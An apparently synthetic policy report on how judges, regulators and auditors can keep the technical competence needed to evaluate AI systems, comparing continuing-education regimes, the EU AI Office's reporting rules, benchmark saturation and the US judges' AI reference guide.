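# Keeping judges, regulators and auditors competent as AI changes

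## What competence requires of an overseer, and how quickly it goes out of date

Courts, regulators and audit firms increasingly have to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems that other people built. A judge decides whether a jury may see the output of a face-matching program. A regulator decides whether to accept a developer's account of a new model's dangers. An auditor tests software that ranks job applicants and signs a statement about the result. In this report, an *overseer* is a judge, regulator or auditor whose decisions depend on a technical judgment about someone else's AI system.

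Overseers qualify for their posts once and then hold them for years or decades. Keeping the knowledge and skill a post requires over that time is called continuing competence. Many professions try to secure it through continuing professional development (CPD), the learning they expect or require of qualified members. AI puts an unusual strain on such arrangements because AI systems change within months, while courses, manuals and staffing plans change over years.

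### Three decisions

In US federal courts, Evidence Rule 702 sets the standard of reliability for expert witnesses. It covers AI output when a testifying expert relies on it, but does not clearly cover output that a party offers without an expert, for instance through a technician who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and does not know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal evidence rules, has drafted a new Rule 707 to cover such output. Under the May 2026 draft, the party offering the output would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert.

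According to the note attached to the draft, a judge would consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access. Suppose a developer reports that its program makes errors in 1% of comparisons. If the developer measured that rate on sharp passport photographs, a judge can infer little from it about the program's accuracy on a blurred frame from a shop camera. The draft is not law, but a judge weighing such evidence under the present rules can hardly avoid these questions.

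The EU AI Office is the clearest example among regulators. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots). Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

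Much of what the Office reads comes in "Model Reports", which developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must supply for their riskiest models. The code, as given in *AI Act Documents*, requires the developer to justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable, give its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must also supply the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and an account of how the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. The official needs that account because, when a model fails a test of some dangerous skill, the official has to decide whether the model lacks the skill or the testers gave up too early. Martino Lena argues that developers constantly make choices about what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive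 and when to stop testing, and that no one obliges them to disclose these as choices. If so, an official needs enough knowledge to recognize when a developer has presented a decision as a finding.

An auditor of a hiring tool needs to understand chance variation, even though a bias audit, which tests whether a system selects or scores demographic groups at different rates, is largely arithmetic. Imagine a tool that passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Women pass at three-quarters of the men's rate, but the standard error of the ten-point gap (the typical size of chance variation in it) is about 6.7 points, so chance could easily have produced the gap. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same pass rates, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. An auditor who does not understand this can wrongly condemn a tool or wrongly clear one.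 Even a correct calculation is of little use if the vendor has replaced the underlying model since the employer collected the data.

### Durable concepts and perishable facts

Some of the knowledge behind these decisions stays useful for a long time. An overseer can still use what they properly learned ten years ago about what training data are, what an error rate measures, why a small sample misleads, and how a test can give a false picture. Other knowledge goes out of date sooner, including what current models can do, how people get around their safeguards, and which tests still distinguish one model from another.

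In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the US judges' science manual, Baker and Hobart (2025) focus almost entirely on knowledge that will last. They say a judge need not know how the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but should know that machines can outdo people at certain tasks. Nor does a judge need to know how to label training data, as long as the judge knows that data quality affects accuracy. They want judges to be able to ask how a party is using a system and whether its makers designed it for that use, whether the fact finder understands its limits and biases, whether its output is reliable and legally admissible, and whether a human or an algorithm made any judicial decision. They acknowledge that "the field will change before this reference guide goes to print."

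This seems the right choice for a printed book, though it leaves a gap. The question "Is this system reliable for this purpose?" will still be useful decades from now, but in any given case the answer has to come from somebody who knows the system in front of the court.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, show how quickly an overseer's knowledge of AI can go out of date. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its observed ceiling and their scores are too close to rank them reliably. To measure saturation, the study took the top five models on each benchmark and divided the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap. It then converted the result, R, into an index equal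 to exp(−R²). A gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, which the study classes as high saturation, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02, which it classes as low.

The "nearly half" figure depends on how the researchers counted each test's questions. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, which widens the margins of error and makes models look more alike. When they used the full number, only 18% of benchmarks remained in the same one of five saturation bands, although the ranking from least to most saturated stayed broadly similar. It is safer to conclude only that many popular tests have lost much of their power to separate the leading models.

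Trusting only new tests doesn't protect an overseer from saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference either, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so that result is weak. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, a saturated test may still work as a coarse filter while being a poor guide to fine differences. If a developer tells a regulator that its new model scores no higher on a hazard test than last year's model, which everyone considered safe, the regulator has to know whether that test could have registered a difference. The general point that tests can lose this ability is durable, but knowledge of which tests have lost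 it by this December is perishable.

### Knowledge held and knowledge borrowed

An overseer does not need to have all of this expertise personally. In-house expertise is technical knowledge held by the judge or by an authority's permanent staff, such as the AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 people in July 2026 according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Borrowed expertise comes from outsiders, for a single case or a fixed term. Expert witnesses provide it to courts, and a scientific panel of independent experts provides it to the AI Office.

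Authorities mix the two. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Office gave its advisory forum an overview of recent technical developments, including new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. In May the US evidence committee, made up mostly of judges and practising lawyers, decided to have outside technology experts vet its draft rule at the autumn meeting before going any further.

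Borrowing expertise from working specialists suits facts that go out of date quickly, because specialists keep up with them as part of their job. It is a poor substitute for understanding the concepts that last. Somebody still has to choose the specialist, ask the right question and notice when the answer does not follow from the data, and a judge or official who cannot do so has in effect handed over the decision. Independence is also a problem, since the people with the most current knowledge often have ties to the developers. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, disclose that some members of the coalition behind their benchmark study, including co-authors, had contributed to models or reported evaluations that the study analyses.

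### The cycles compared

Leading developers now release models weeks or months apart. Anthropic published the system card (the report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of that month. By contrast, the December 2025 edition of the judges' science manual was its first update in 15 years, Emily Gardner reported in Eos.

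Rule-making falls in between. By May 2026 the evidence committee had spent three years studying AI evidence, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. If the rule is ever adopted, the process would have taken more than six years. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

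| Cycle | Usual length |
|---|---|
| Releases of leading AI models | Weeks to months |
| Updates of Model Reports on a developer's most capable models, under the EU code | Six months at most, with exceptions |
| Developers' reviews of their own safety frameworks, under the EU code | 12 months at most |
| A CPD cycle | One to three years |
| A large lawsuit | Several years |
| A US federal evidence rule on AI | More than six years |
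| Editions of the US judges' science manual | 15 years, most recently |

The EU reporting cycle comes closest to the pace of the technology and regularly gives the regulator new facts, but those facts come from the company under scrutiny. In a long lawsuit, by contrast, the judge often needs to know what a system could do when the dispute arose, several versions ago, so knowing the latest model may be irrelevant.

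### An illustration with an assumed half-life

A small calculation gives a feel for what these intervals imply. Assume that an overseer's perishable knowledge loses half its value every h months, and that a course or new manual restores it fully every T months. After t months the remaining share is 2^(−t/h). Averaging that over the whole period between renewals gives:

average level = h/(T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

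With h set at 12 months, the results are as follows.

| Renewal | Average level | Level just before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 85% | 71% |
| Every year | 72% | 50% |
| Every 2 years | 54% | 25% |
| Every 3 years | 42% | 13% |
| Every 15 years | 10% | Practically zero |

The 12-month half-life is an assumption, so the percentages are not measurements. They depend only on the ratio of the renewal interval (T) to the half-life (h). If the half-life is six months, yearly renewal gives 54% rather than 72%.

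The calculation's largest omission is that knowledge of durable concepts decays far more slowly. If its half-life is ten years, again purely for illustration, renewal every three years keeps the average at 90%, and even a 15-year gap leaves it at 62%. A manual that comes out every 15 years may therefore be tolerable for teaching what an error rate is but useless for teaching what this year's models can do. The calculation also assumes that courses restore everything and that overseers learn nothing between them, but a judge with three AI cases in a year will learn a good deal from the parties. Real decay is also uneven, since one release can overturn several beliefs in a day and little may then change for weeks.

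### Four levels of evidence that training works

Renewal helps only if the training works, and people mean different things by that. The usual vocabulary comes from Donald Kirkpatrick, who in 1959 and 1960 proposed four levels at which to evaluate a course. Arthur (2003) still found the scheme the most popular one four decades later. For a judge who takes a course on AI evidence, the levels look like this:

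- **Satisfaction:** the judge liked the course or found it useful.
- **Knowledge:** the judge can explain afterwards why an error rate depends on the test population.
- **Behaviour:** in a later hearing, the judge asks for the validation data.
- **Results:** the judge's rulings let in reliable evidence and keep out unreliable evidence more often than before.

Alliger and Janak (1989) identified a problem with this scheme: its users assume that each level is more informative than the one below, that the levels cause one another, and that they rise and fall together.

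The last assumption is the easiest to check. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) pooled 111 correlations from 34 studies of training. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect one. How much trainees liked a course had a correlation of only 0.02 with what they knew immediately afterwards. Knowledge and other learning measures had a correlation of only 0.11 with later performance on the job. Trainees' own opinion of how useful the course would be had a slightly higher correlation with job performance, at 0.18, perhaps because trainees know whether their workplace will let them apply what they have learned.

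These figures come from workplace training in general, and they do not show that training fails. If a successful course improved everyone's work by the same amount, the correlation between test scores and performance could still be zero. Mismatched measures also explain some of the weakness in the correlations. The average correlation was 0.16 when both measures closely matched the course content, and 0.04 when one of them did not. Even so, satisfaction with a course does not show that people learned anything from it, and a good test score does not show that someone will act differently at work.

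Yet most of the evidence is about the lower levels. According to a trade association's figures from the mid-1990s, cited by Alliger and colleagues, companies checked satisfaction for over 90% of courses, knowledge for about a third, behaviour for about a tenth and results for almost none. Results are especially hard to measure for overseers. A judge who starts excluding more AI evidence has changed behaviour, but some of the excluded evidence may have been sound, and often no one will find out. A regulator who accepts a developer's risk report and then sees no accident may have judged well or been lucky.

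## Mandatory continuing education for lawyers, accountants and doctors

Lawyers, accountants and doctors have had to keep up with changing fields for decades. To make them do so, some regulators count hours of training, others ask professionals to judge their own training needs, and a few retest people at intervals. Most members of these professions never have to evaluate an AI system, but much of what researchers know about continuing professional development (CPD) comes from studying them and people in similar jobs.

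### How an hours-based regime works

Most continuing education rules set a number of hours and a deadline. Under the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Notice and Order* (2026), the state's lawyers must complete 24 credit hours every two years, including five in ethics or professionalism. Experienced New York lawyers must also complete 24 hours every two years, according to *Navigating the Future*, a listing by the course provider NACLE. Tennessee lawyers must complete 15 hours a year, according to the Tennessee Commission on Continuing Legal Education. American accountants must usually complete 120 hours over three years, 80 over two or 40 over one. That was already the norm around 2009, when the National Academies' *Continuing Education in Professional Fields Outside of Health Care* compared several professions, and 52 of the 54 US licensing jurisdictions then had such a requirement.

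Regulators also decide which courses count. Under the American Bar Association's model rule, an approved provider must be either an accredited law school or an organization that has run six qualifying activities in the previous three years, and it must be able to show who attended. The range of subjects can be very wide. In Tennessee, a class in speed reading, stress management or budgeting earns credit towards ethics and professionalism.

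Professionals then usually report their own compliance. At the end of each two-year period, New Jersey lawyers certify that they have done their hours, and they keep the paperwork. Californian lawyers attest to theirs under penalty of perjury, according to NACLE's *Using AI in Legal Practice Without Crossing Ethical Lines*, which is written for prospective customers. Accountants sign a statement, and some states check a random sample. The National Academies reported that Pennsylvania verified 10% of renewals. At that rate, an accountant who lied at five renewals in a row would have a 41% chance of being checked at least once. Lawyers who miss the deadline and its grace periods can lose their licence until they make up the hours and pay a reinstatement fee, which was $150 to $500 in 2009.

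No step in this process requires anyone to find out whether the professional learned anything. A spot check can catch someone who skipped the course, but not someone who attended without paying attention.

International Education Standard 7 (IES 7) obliges the national accountancy bodies that belong to the International Federation of Accountants to require continuing professional development (CPD) of their members. These bodies can measure CPD by hours, by evidence of what members have learned, or by a mixture of the two.

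### England gives up counting hours

In 2016 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, dropped its requirement that every solicitor do 16 hours of continuing professional development a year, a quarter of it accredited training. The SRA had come to think that this was a "tick box exercise" for many solicitors, who rushed to reach the total before renewing their practising certificates. A 2013 review of legal education, carried out for the profession's regulators, had heard similar criticism. One solicitor told the reviewers that the purpose of the requirement might be to show "you've spent 16 hours a year pretending to learn something". The review's discussion of training after qualification, LETR's *Continuing Competence*, objected that the system rewarded the hours lawyers attended rather than what they could do afterwards.

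Solicitors now have to reflect on their work, identify what they need to learn, learn it, and declare each year that they have done so. Looking up a recent decision to advise a client counts as learning. This approach is attractive for overseers of AI because no fixed syllabus can anticipate which system they will face next. But it depends on people recognizing what they don't know, and someone who has never heard that an error rate depends on the test population will not list it as a learning need.

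The SRA's first evaluation, *Understanding implementation of our approach to continuing competence* (2019), used an online survey with 463 responses, a review of 20 randomly selected firms, and the annual declarations. In the survey, 52% of respondents said solicitors were doing about as much training as before, 40% said more and 9% said less. Of the respondents, 39% thought the change had improved solicitors' competence, and 10% thought it had reduced technical legal competence.

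These are opinions, and many respondents were in effect judging their own work. In the full survey results, set out in the SRA's *Report for evaluation of changes to continuing competence* (2018), 35% of responses came from sole practitioners. The survey had no comparison group and no independent measure of quality, so it could not have detected a decline that solicitors had not noticed. The SRA said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about competence.

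Training habits seem to have changed little. Respondents estimated that technical law took up 57% of training before the reform and 52% after it, while ethics rose from 20.5% to 22.8%. Eight of the 20 firms kept their own hours targets, which ranged from 15 to 104 hours a year.

The SRA has since concentrated on training records. According to the SRA's *Strengthening our continuing competence approach* (2026), 65% of solicitors in a landlord and tenant law sample listed their training without explaining why they needed it, as did 47% of those in a probate sample. More than 70% of a family law sample had recorded no ethics training in the review period. The SRA's *Annual assessment of continuing competence 2026* (2026) reports that all 123 solicitors in a later check of criminal and civil law had done some training, but that just under half of the records did not explain how the solicitor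 had identified the need for it. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the training.

Complaints are no better a guide to competence. Competence-related reports to the SRA rose from 2,720 in 2024 to 4,038 in 2025, but their share of all reports stayed at 23%. In the 2025 annual declaration, 606 solicitors admitted that they had not met its terms, and in most cases the SRA accepted the reason, such as illness or maternity leave. That figure excludes any who made a false declaration. A decade after the reform, the SRA's monitoring gives a fair picture of how solicitors document their learning, but it cannot show whether ending fixed hours made them better or worse at their jobs.

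In April 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) proposed tightening the system from the 2027/28 practising year. Solicitors would have to record what they needed to learn, how they identified those needs, and what they did about them, and spend three hours a year discussing ethical dilemmas in groups of three to twelve. Manchester Law Society's *SRA Continuing Competence Consultation* (2026) notes that the SRA is not proposing a return to mandatory CPD hours, although the ethics requirement would itself be a small hours requirement. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, welcomed compulsory ethics training but warned of administrative and financial burdens, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Continuing competence format proposed by SRA "overly restrictive and impractical"*.

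A third proposal matters more for a fast-moving subject. The SRA wants a standing power to order some or all solicitors to complete specific training when it finds a problem. In its example, it issues new guidance, builds an online course on it and gives the whole profession two months to complete the course. It considered asking its supervisor, the Legal Services Board, for approval each time, but rejected this as too slow. A regulator with this power could respond to a new kind of AI failure within months, if it noticed the failure and knew what to teach.

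### Rules that mention AI

New Jersey now requires lawyers to spend one of their 24 hours of continuing education in each two-year cycle on "technology-related subjects". The first to report on it will be those whose cycle ends in December 2027. The definition includes AI, and generative AI specifically, but also cybersecurity, electronic evidence, legal research and the supervision of outside vendors. A lawyer could therefore comply fully by taking an hour on preventing data breaches, without learning anything about AI.

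Requirements elsewhere are looser or less direct. New York has required one hour of training on cybersecurity, privacy and data protection since July 2023. California has a credit category for technology in legal practice, and NACLE offers a one-hour webinar for it on the ethical use of AI for $50. In England, the SRA proposed in October 2026 to add AI to its statement of solicitor competence, according to Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026). Solicitors would have to check AI output against primary sources and consider developments in technology when keeping their competence up to date. Aspiring solicitors take an exam based on the statement, but qualified solicitors only assess themselves against it.

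Courts sometimes order training as a penalty. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *New Jersey High Court Calls for CLE on Artificial Intelligence* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay opposing counsel $4,000 and take a course on citations invented by AI.

These measures mostly address lawyers' own use of AI, which is different from overseeing it. Learning to check a chatbot's citations makes a lawyer less likely to embarrass a client, but hardly helps them judge whether a vendor tested its hiring software on the right applicants. The required training is also short, and one hour every two years can do little to keep a lawyer's knowledge of AI systems current.

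### Whether training changes practice

In *Can Continuing Legal Education Pass the Test?* (2022), the Georgetown law professor Rima Sirota makes the most direct case against compulsory continuing legal education. Sirota argues that nobody has shown that it improves lawyers' work, even though it takes a good deal of their time and money. Sirota looks for guidance in medicine, where researchers have tested continuing education properly.

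The medical evidence is slightly more encouraging than a sceptic might expect. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), a systematic review from the health research organization Cochrane, covers 215 studies with more than 28,000 health professionals. The reviewers looked for randomized trials comparing professionals who attended courses, seminars or workshops with others who did not, or who received something else. Their last search was in November 2016.

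For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a doctor follows a recommended practice, the reviewers compared trained and untrained groups and adjusted for differences that existed before the training. Across 65 comparisons, the average gain was 6.79 percentage points. If 50% of an untrained group followed the recommendation, about 57% of a similar trained group would. For trials that measured practice on a continuous scale, the reviewers calculated a percentage change relative to the untrained group.

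| Outcome | Average gain | Median gain | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following recommended practice (yes or no) | 6.79 points | 4.00 points | 0.29 to 13.00 points |
| Following recommended practice (continuous scale) | 44.36% | 20.00% | 6.00% to 65.00% |
| Patients' health (yes or no) | 3.30 points | 0.10 points | 0.00 to 4.00 points |
| Patients' health (continuous scale) | 8.35% | 2.00% | −1.00% to 21.00% |

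In every row the average is well above the median, so a minority of very successful courses pulls it up. The narrow 95% confidence interval for the first average, 6.62 to 6.97 points, applies only to the average and doesn't predict what any given course will achieve. A quarter of the comparisons showed a gain of 0.29 points or less. The effect on patients was smaller still, at a tenth of a point or less in half of the yes-or-no comparisons. Cochrane rates the certainty of these results as "moderate" and concludes that educational meetings probably improve practice slightly and patients' health even less.

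This answers part of Sirota's challenge. Professional training can change what people do at work, and there is no obvious reason why lawyers would be an exception. But the trials typically tested a course designed to change a particular practice, and then measured that practice. Under a compulsory hours rule, professionals can choose almost any approved course, including speed reading, and regulators hope that their work improves in general. The figures in the table, even if all correct, therefore don't establish that the rule works.

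There is little direct evidence about such rules, even in medicine. American doctors who faced stricter CPD requirements did somewhat better in a national certification examination, moving from the 50th percentile to the 54th, but the study did not link this to better treatment. The totals of 24 and 120 hours are administrative conventions. Nobody has established an optimal number of hours for health professionals, or shown that a one-year cycle works better than a three-year one.

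Researchers disagree about the best form of training. Several syntheses of health research conclude that lectures alone add knowledge but barely change performance, and that training works better when it is interactive, mixes methods and revisits the subject over a longer period. Cochrane's reviewers are much less sure, because only three of their studies, with 370 professionals, directly compared interactive with lecture-based meetings on yes-or-no measures of practice, and they rate the certainty of that evidence as very low. When they compared results across all the trials, lectures were even associated with larger gains, though the courses differed in many other ways that could easily confound the comparison. It is reasonable to prefer interactive, repeated training, but its superiority is not settled. Online training generally works about as well as face-to-face training, and it suits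 training on AI because providers can revise online courses quickly.

Officials resemble AI regulators more than doctors do. A review for the UK civil service, Government Skills' *Effective Professional Development Design in a Civil Service Context* (2025), found 27 studies, 20 of them independent of one another. Participants included tax professionals, policymakers, probation officers and call centre workers, and 19 of the papers report randomized trials. Results were in a positive direction in 15 of 16 independent studies.

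That last figure counts only the direction of each result, so a tiny gain counts as much as a large one. Still, if training did nothing and each result were equally likely to be positive or negative, 15 or more positives out of 16 would turn up only about once in 3,900 tries. Journals' preference for positive findings could account for some of the imbalance, though probably not for all of it. The problem is that the studies mostly measured skill. Only six measured performance or productivity at work, and one of those found a statistically significant gain. The other five do not prove that training failed, since a small study can easily miss a modest effect. Nearly all of the performance results came from workers such as call centre staff, whose output is relatively easy to count, unlike a regulator's judgment.

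Defenders of compulsory education can also point out that the quality of legal work is hard to measure, so the lack of proof is weak evidence either way. That is true, but it could be used to defend any programme, and it does not help decide how many hours to require. They also appeal to public confidence. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, told the 2013 review that clients and the public would not accept less CPD. This is a political reason to keep a requirement and has no bearing on whether the requirement works. Their better argument comes from England, where abolishing required hours did not by itself produce a system with stronger evidence behind it. Sirota's criticism still holds, although it is a stronger objection to the compulsory hours than to the training itself.

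### Testing people again

Some occupations require people to demonstrate their competence rather than accepting attendance or self-assessment as proof. American pilots must show an instructor every two years that they can still fly safely, in a flight review that includes at least one hour each of ground and flight instruction. Between reviews, pilots who carry passengers must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and must have made them at night if the flight will be at night. To fly on instruments, pilots must have made six instrument approaches in the past six months or pass a proficiency check. American nuclear reactor operators take an annual test on operating the plant, as well as periodic written examinations.

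Research on how skills fade supports short intervals between training sessions. Health workers' ability to manage an emergency airway or use a defibrillator declines within four to six months of training. Skill in keyhole surgery lasts six to eight months, and skill in inserting a dialysis catheter lasts about a year. Complex skills that people seldom use need refreshing most often. Paramedics lose competence during long periods on standby, and a judge who sees AI evidence once every two years is in a similar position.

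It is harder to show that repeated testing improves results. Every licensed pilot must take the checks, so there is no comparable group of unchecked pilots to show whether they reduce accidents. Medicine allows a better comparison, because American specialists in internal medicine who were certified before 1990 kept their certificates for life, while later ones had to recertify, which included passing another examination. In a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, Bradley Gray and colleagues compared doctors certified just before the change with those certified just after it. The requirement made no detectable difference to how often their older patients entered hospital with conditions that good outpatient care can prevent, although the cost of care grew slightly less. Gray worked for the board that issues the certificates, which makes the disappointing main result easier to believe. However,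 the study tested the whole recertification programme, not just the examination, and hospital admissions are a very indirect measure of what an examination tests.

The 2013 review of English legal education concluded from the wider research, most of it medical, that periodic revalidation has at least some positive effect, but it found little enthusiasm for it among lawyers. In its survey, 86% of respondents thought continuing professional development (CPD) was a reliable way to assure competence and 96% thought learning on the job was, but only 58% thought so of revalidation, including just over a third of barristers. Many respondents imagined having to repeat their qualifying examinations. The revalidation scheme for British doctors has no general examination and relies on regular appraisal, CPD and patient feedback over five years.

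Tests can also show people what to study. Dental hygienists in British Columbia take an open-book online assessment, draw up a learning plan for their weaker areas, and later record how they applied what they learned. The assessment can reveal gaps that the professional did not suspect, which addresses the main weakness of the English system.

### What carries over to AI

Most of this research concerns skills that change little over time. Using a defibrillator will be much the same next spring as it is today, so a refresher can repeat the original course. Overseers also forget what they know about AI if they don't use it, but part of that knowledge becomes false as well. Repeating last year's course would then reinforce the errors, and an exam with old questions would reward people for remembering them. More frequent training helps only if someone revises the material equally often, which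 rules requiring a set number of training hours don't ensure.

The Cochrane trials also measured people against a recommended practice. Some parts of AI oversight have an equivalent: few experts would dispute that a judge should ask which population a system's developers tested it on, or that an auditor should check whether the vendor has changed the model since collecting the data. A course could plausibly make such questions more common, and Cochrane found signs that training works better on simple behaviours than on complex ones. Deciding whether a developer's answer is good enough is a complex behaviour, and competent specialists may disagree about it, so the medical results give little reason for confidence that a course would improve those decisions.

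Pilots also get feedback from the instructor in the next seat, whereas a judge who wrongly admits the output of a face-matching program may never learn of the mistake. Cochrane's exploratory analysis associated feedback with larger gains. Training would have to supply the feedback that the job does not, perhaps through an exercise modeled on the flight review. A regulator could give its officials an invented safety report with known flaws, such as a hazard test too easy to distinguish the new model from the old one, and see who finds them. New reports each year would keep the exercise current, and the scores would be a closer measure of the work than attendance is. Good scores would still not prove that officials make better decisions on real reports, where the flaws are not known in advance.

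## How US judges are taught about AI

American judges need technical judgment because the Supreme Court made them responsible for screening out unreliable expert evidence. For decades, many courts had asked only whether other specialists generally accepted an expert's method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Court ruled that the trial judge must decide whether the method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the expert's testimony. It suggested that judges consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it was wrong, what standards governed its use, and how widely specialists accepted it. In 1999 the Court extended this duty from science to other technical expertise.

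Under the older test, a judge could defer to specialists on whether a method was sound. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part from *Daubert*, worried that the decision would require judges to become amateur scientists. AI makes this worry more pressing. Peer review and general acceptance take years, and the vendor may have replaced the program by then. Judges are left with testing and error rates, the factors for which they depend most on their own understanding.

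Judges also have less room than before to leave doubts about an expert's reliability to the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that many courts did this, but since 2023 Rule 702 has explicitly required the party offering the expert to first persuade the judge that the evidence more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

### The judges' manual

Much of the teaching comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. Its courses are voluntary, and federal judges, unlike most of the lawyers who appear before them, have no required training hours. The Center also publishes the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The manual first appeared in 1994. The third edition came out in 2011, and the fourth followed a little over 14 years later.

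The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help judges spot the issues that parties commonly dispute in a field and reach an informed view of them. This edition added guides to computer science, AI and eyewitness identification, and the Federal Judicial Center sends printed copies to the federal judiciary. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos that she had read the manual to supplement what the lawyers told her, and sometimes to replace it.

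Two law professors, Baker and Hobart, wrote the AI guide mainly to teach judges what to ask. They built it on four sets of questions, which cover a system's purpose, its limits, its admissibility and its part in any judicial decision. The last set also covers whether the decision is recorded in a way that would allow an appeal.

Each set leads to more detailed questions. The list on bias alone has 19 entries, many with several questions. Judges should ask who chose the training data, whether those data are stale, whether a harmless-looking factor stands in for race or age, and how often the system gives false positives and false negatives. In one of the guide's examples, a hiring tool favoured applicants who had replaced their computer's default web browser. Its makers wanted to find people who were good with technology, but browser choice turned out to be a proxy for age.

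The guide's discussion of facial recognition shows how a judge can prevent a serious misunderstanding by asking what a number measures, without knowing how the software compares faces. The FBI reported that its system was 86% accurate at finding the right person, provided that the search could produce a list of 50 possible matches. This means that in 86% of searches the right face was somewhere on the list, along with 49 wrong ones. In the other 14%, everyone on the list was the wrong person. A juror who hears only "86% accurate" may well conclude that the defendant is 86% likely to be the person in the picture.

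Baker and Hobart also write that if the party offering the evidence cannot answer these questions satisfactorily, or has not prepared to, judges "might well be skeptical" of the evidence's reliability. An expert who cannot answer them may not be qualified to testify about that application. This approach is clever because it makes the party that wants to use the AI responsible for having current technical knowledge. It works less well when that party gives a confident but misleading answer.

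Judges usually learn new subjects from earlier rulings as well as from manuals, but according to the guide, precedent will be of limited help with AI. Once courts had accepted a standard method of DNA testing, later judges could largely rely on that acceptance. An AI tool's accuracy, by contrast, can change over time, and a ruling about one application is of little use in judging another. Baker and Hobart therefore advise courts to examine how a system performed at the moment in dispute as well as in its makers' tests. If they are right, each judge has to assess more of the evidence afresh, so education matters more than in a field where one leading case settled the question.

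### What the guide says about newer AI

The guide's account of language models is sound but brief. It describes how they turn pieces of words into numbers and use statistics to continue a text, and it warns that they invent facts and court cases. It reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, approached the 90th percentile on the bar exam while getting about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong. Baker and Hobart also mention GPT-5, which was released in the summer of 2025, a few months before the guide was published.

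Most of the guide's structure, though, suits an earlier kind of AI that classifies images, scores defendants or recommends products. One of its eleven technical points for judges covers invented content, but only in a single sentence that refers back to an earlier passage. Baker and Hobart describe current AI as "narrow", meaning good at one kind of task, and place language models between that and human-level intelligence. To show how much experts disagree about when machines will match people at every task, they cite a survey from 2015 and 2016, in which the median answer among American researchers was 76 years. The survey no longer reflected expert opinion well by the time the manual appeared.

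AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps by using other software, fit the guide's questions less well. The lists on technology, bias and prediction are mostly written for systems that produce an output, such as a score, a match or a text. They include no questions about what tools the system could use, what permissions its owner had given it, or whether anyone kept a log of its steps. If a company's agent deleted records that the other side in a lawsuit wanted to see, those would be among the first things a judge needed to know. The guide's discussion of driverless cars comes closest to covering this, and its reasoning applies well to agents. It explains that a human may control a vehicle at one moment, only watch at the next and have no role soon after, and that courts will have to establish which it was.

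Some of the background is wrong, even about the past. Baker and Hobart write that AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, improved without training data, but that version first learned from records of human games. A successor did without them. They also describe the "agent" in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as an incentive or goal, when the term normally means the system that acts. A judge will probably never need either fact, which gives some support to Baker and Hobart's decision to concentrate on questions.

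### How well questions age

Questions go out of date too, though more slowly than facts about particular models. The first set is about whether a party is using a model for the purpose its makers intended. That works for a face-matching program, but a general-purpose language model is intended for almost any task involving text, so the answer helps a judge very little. If a party offers a model's summary of 40,000 emails, a judge would learn more by asking whether anyone has checked the model's summaries of similar collections, and how often they left out something important.

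Questions about training data have a similar problem. A court can check whether the photographs used to train a face-matching program leave out some groups, but it can't practically do the same for a model trained on a large part of the internet. For such a model, evidence of how it performs on the task at hand is more informative. The guide also asks whether a model is "state of the art" and how it compares on benchmarks. These are reasonable questions, but judges who ask them need to know that many benchmarks no longer distinguish between the leading models.

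The guide also repeatedly states that most AI keeps learning as people use it, though a footnote says that some models do not. With today's language models, the larger risk is usually that the vendor replaces one version with another under the same product name. Judges should therefore ask which version produced the evidence and whether it is still available for testing. The guide's advice to examine a system at a particular moment comes close to suggesting these questions, but judges would have to infer them on their own.

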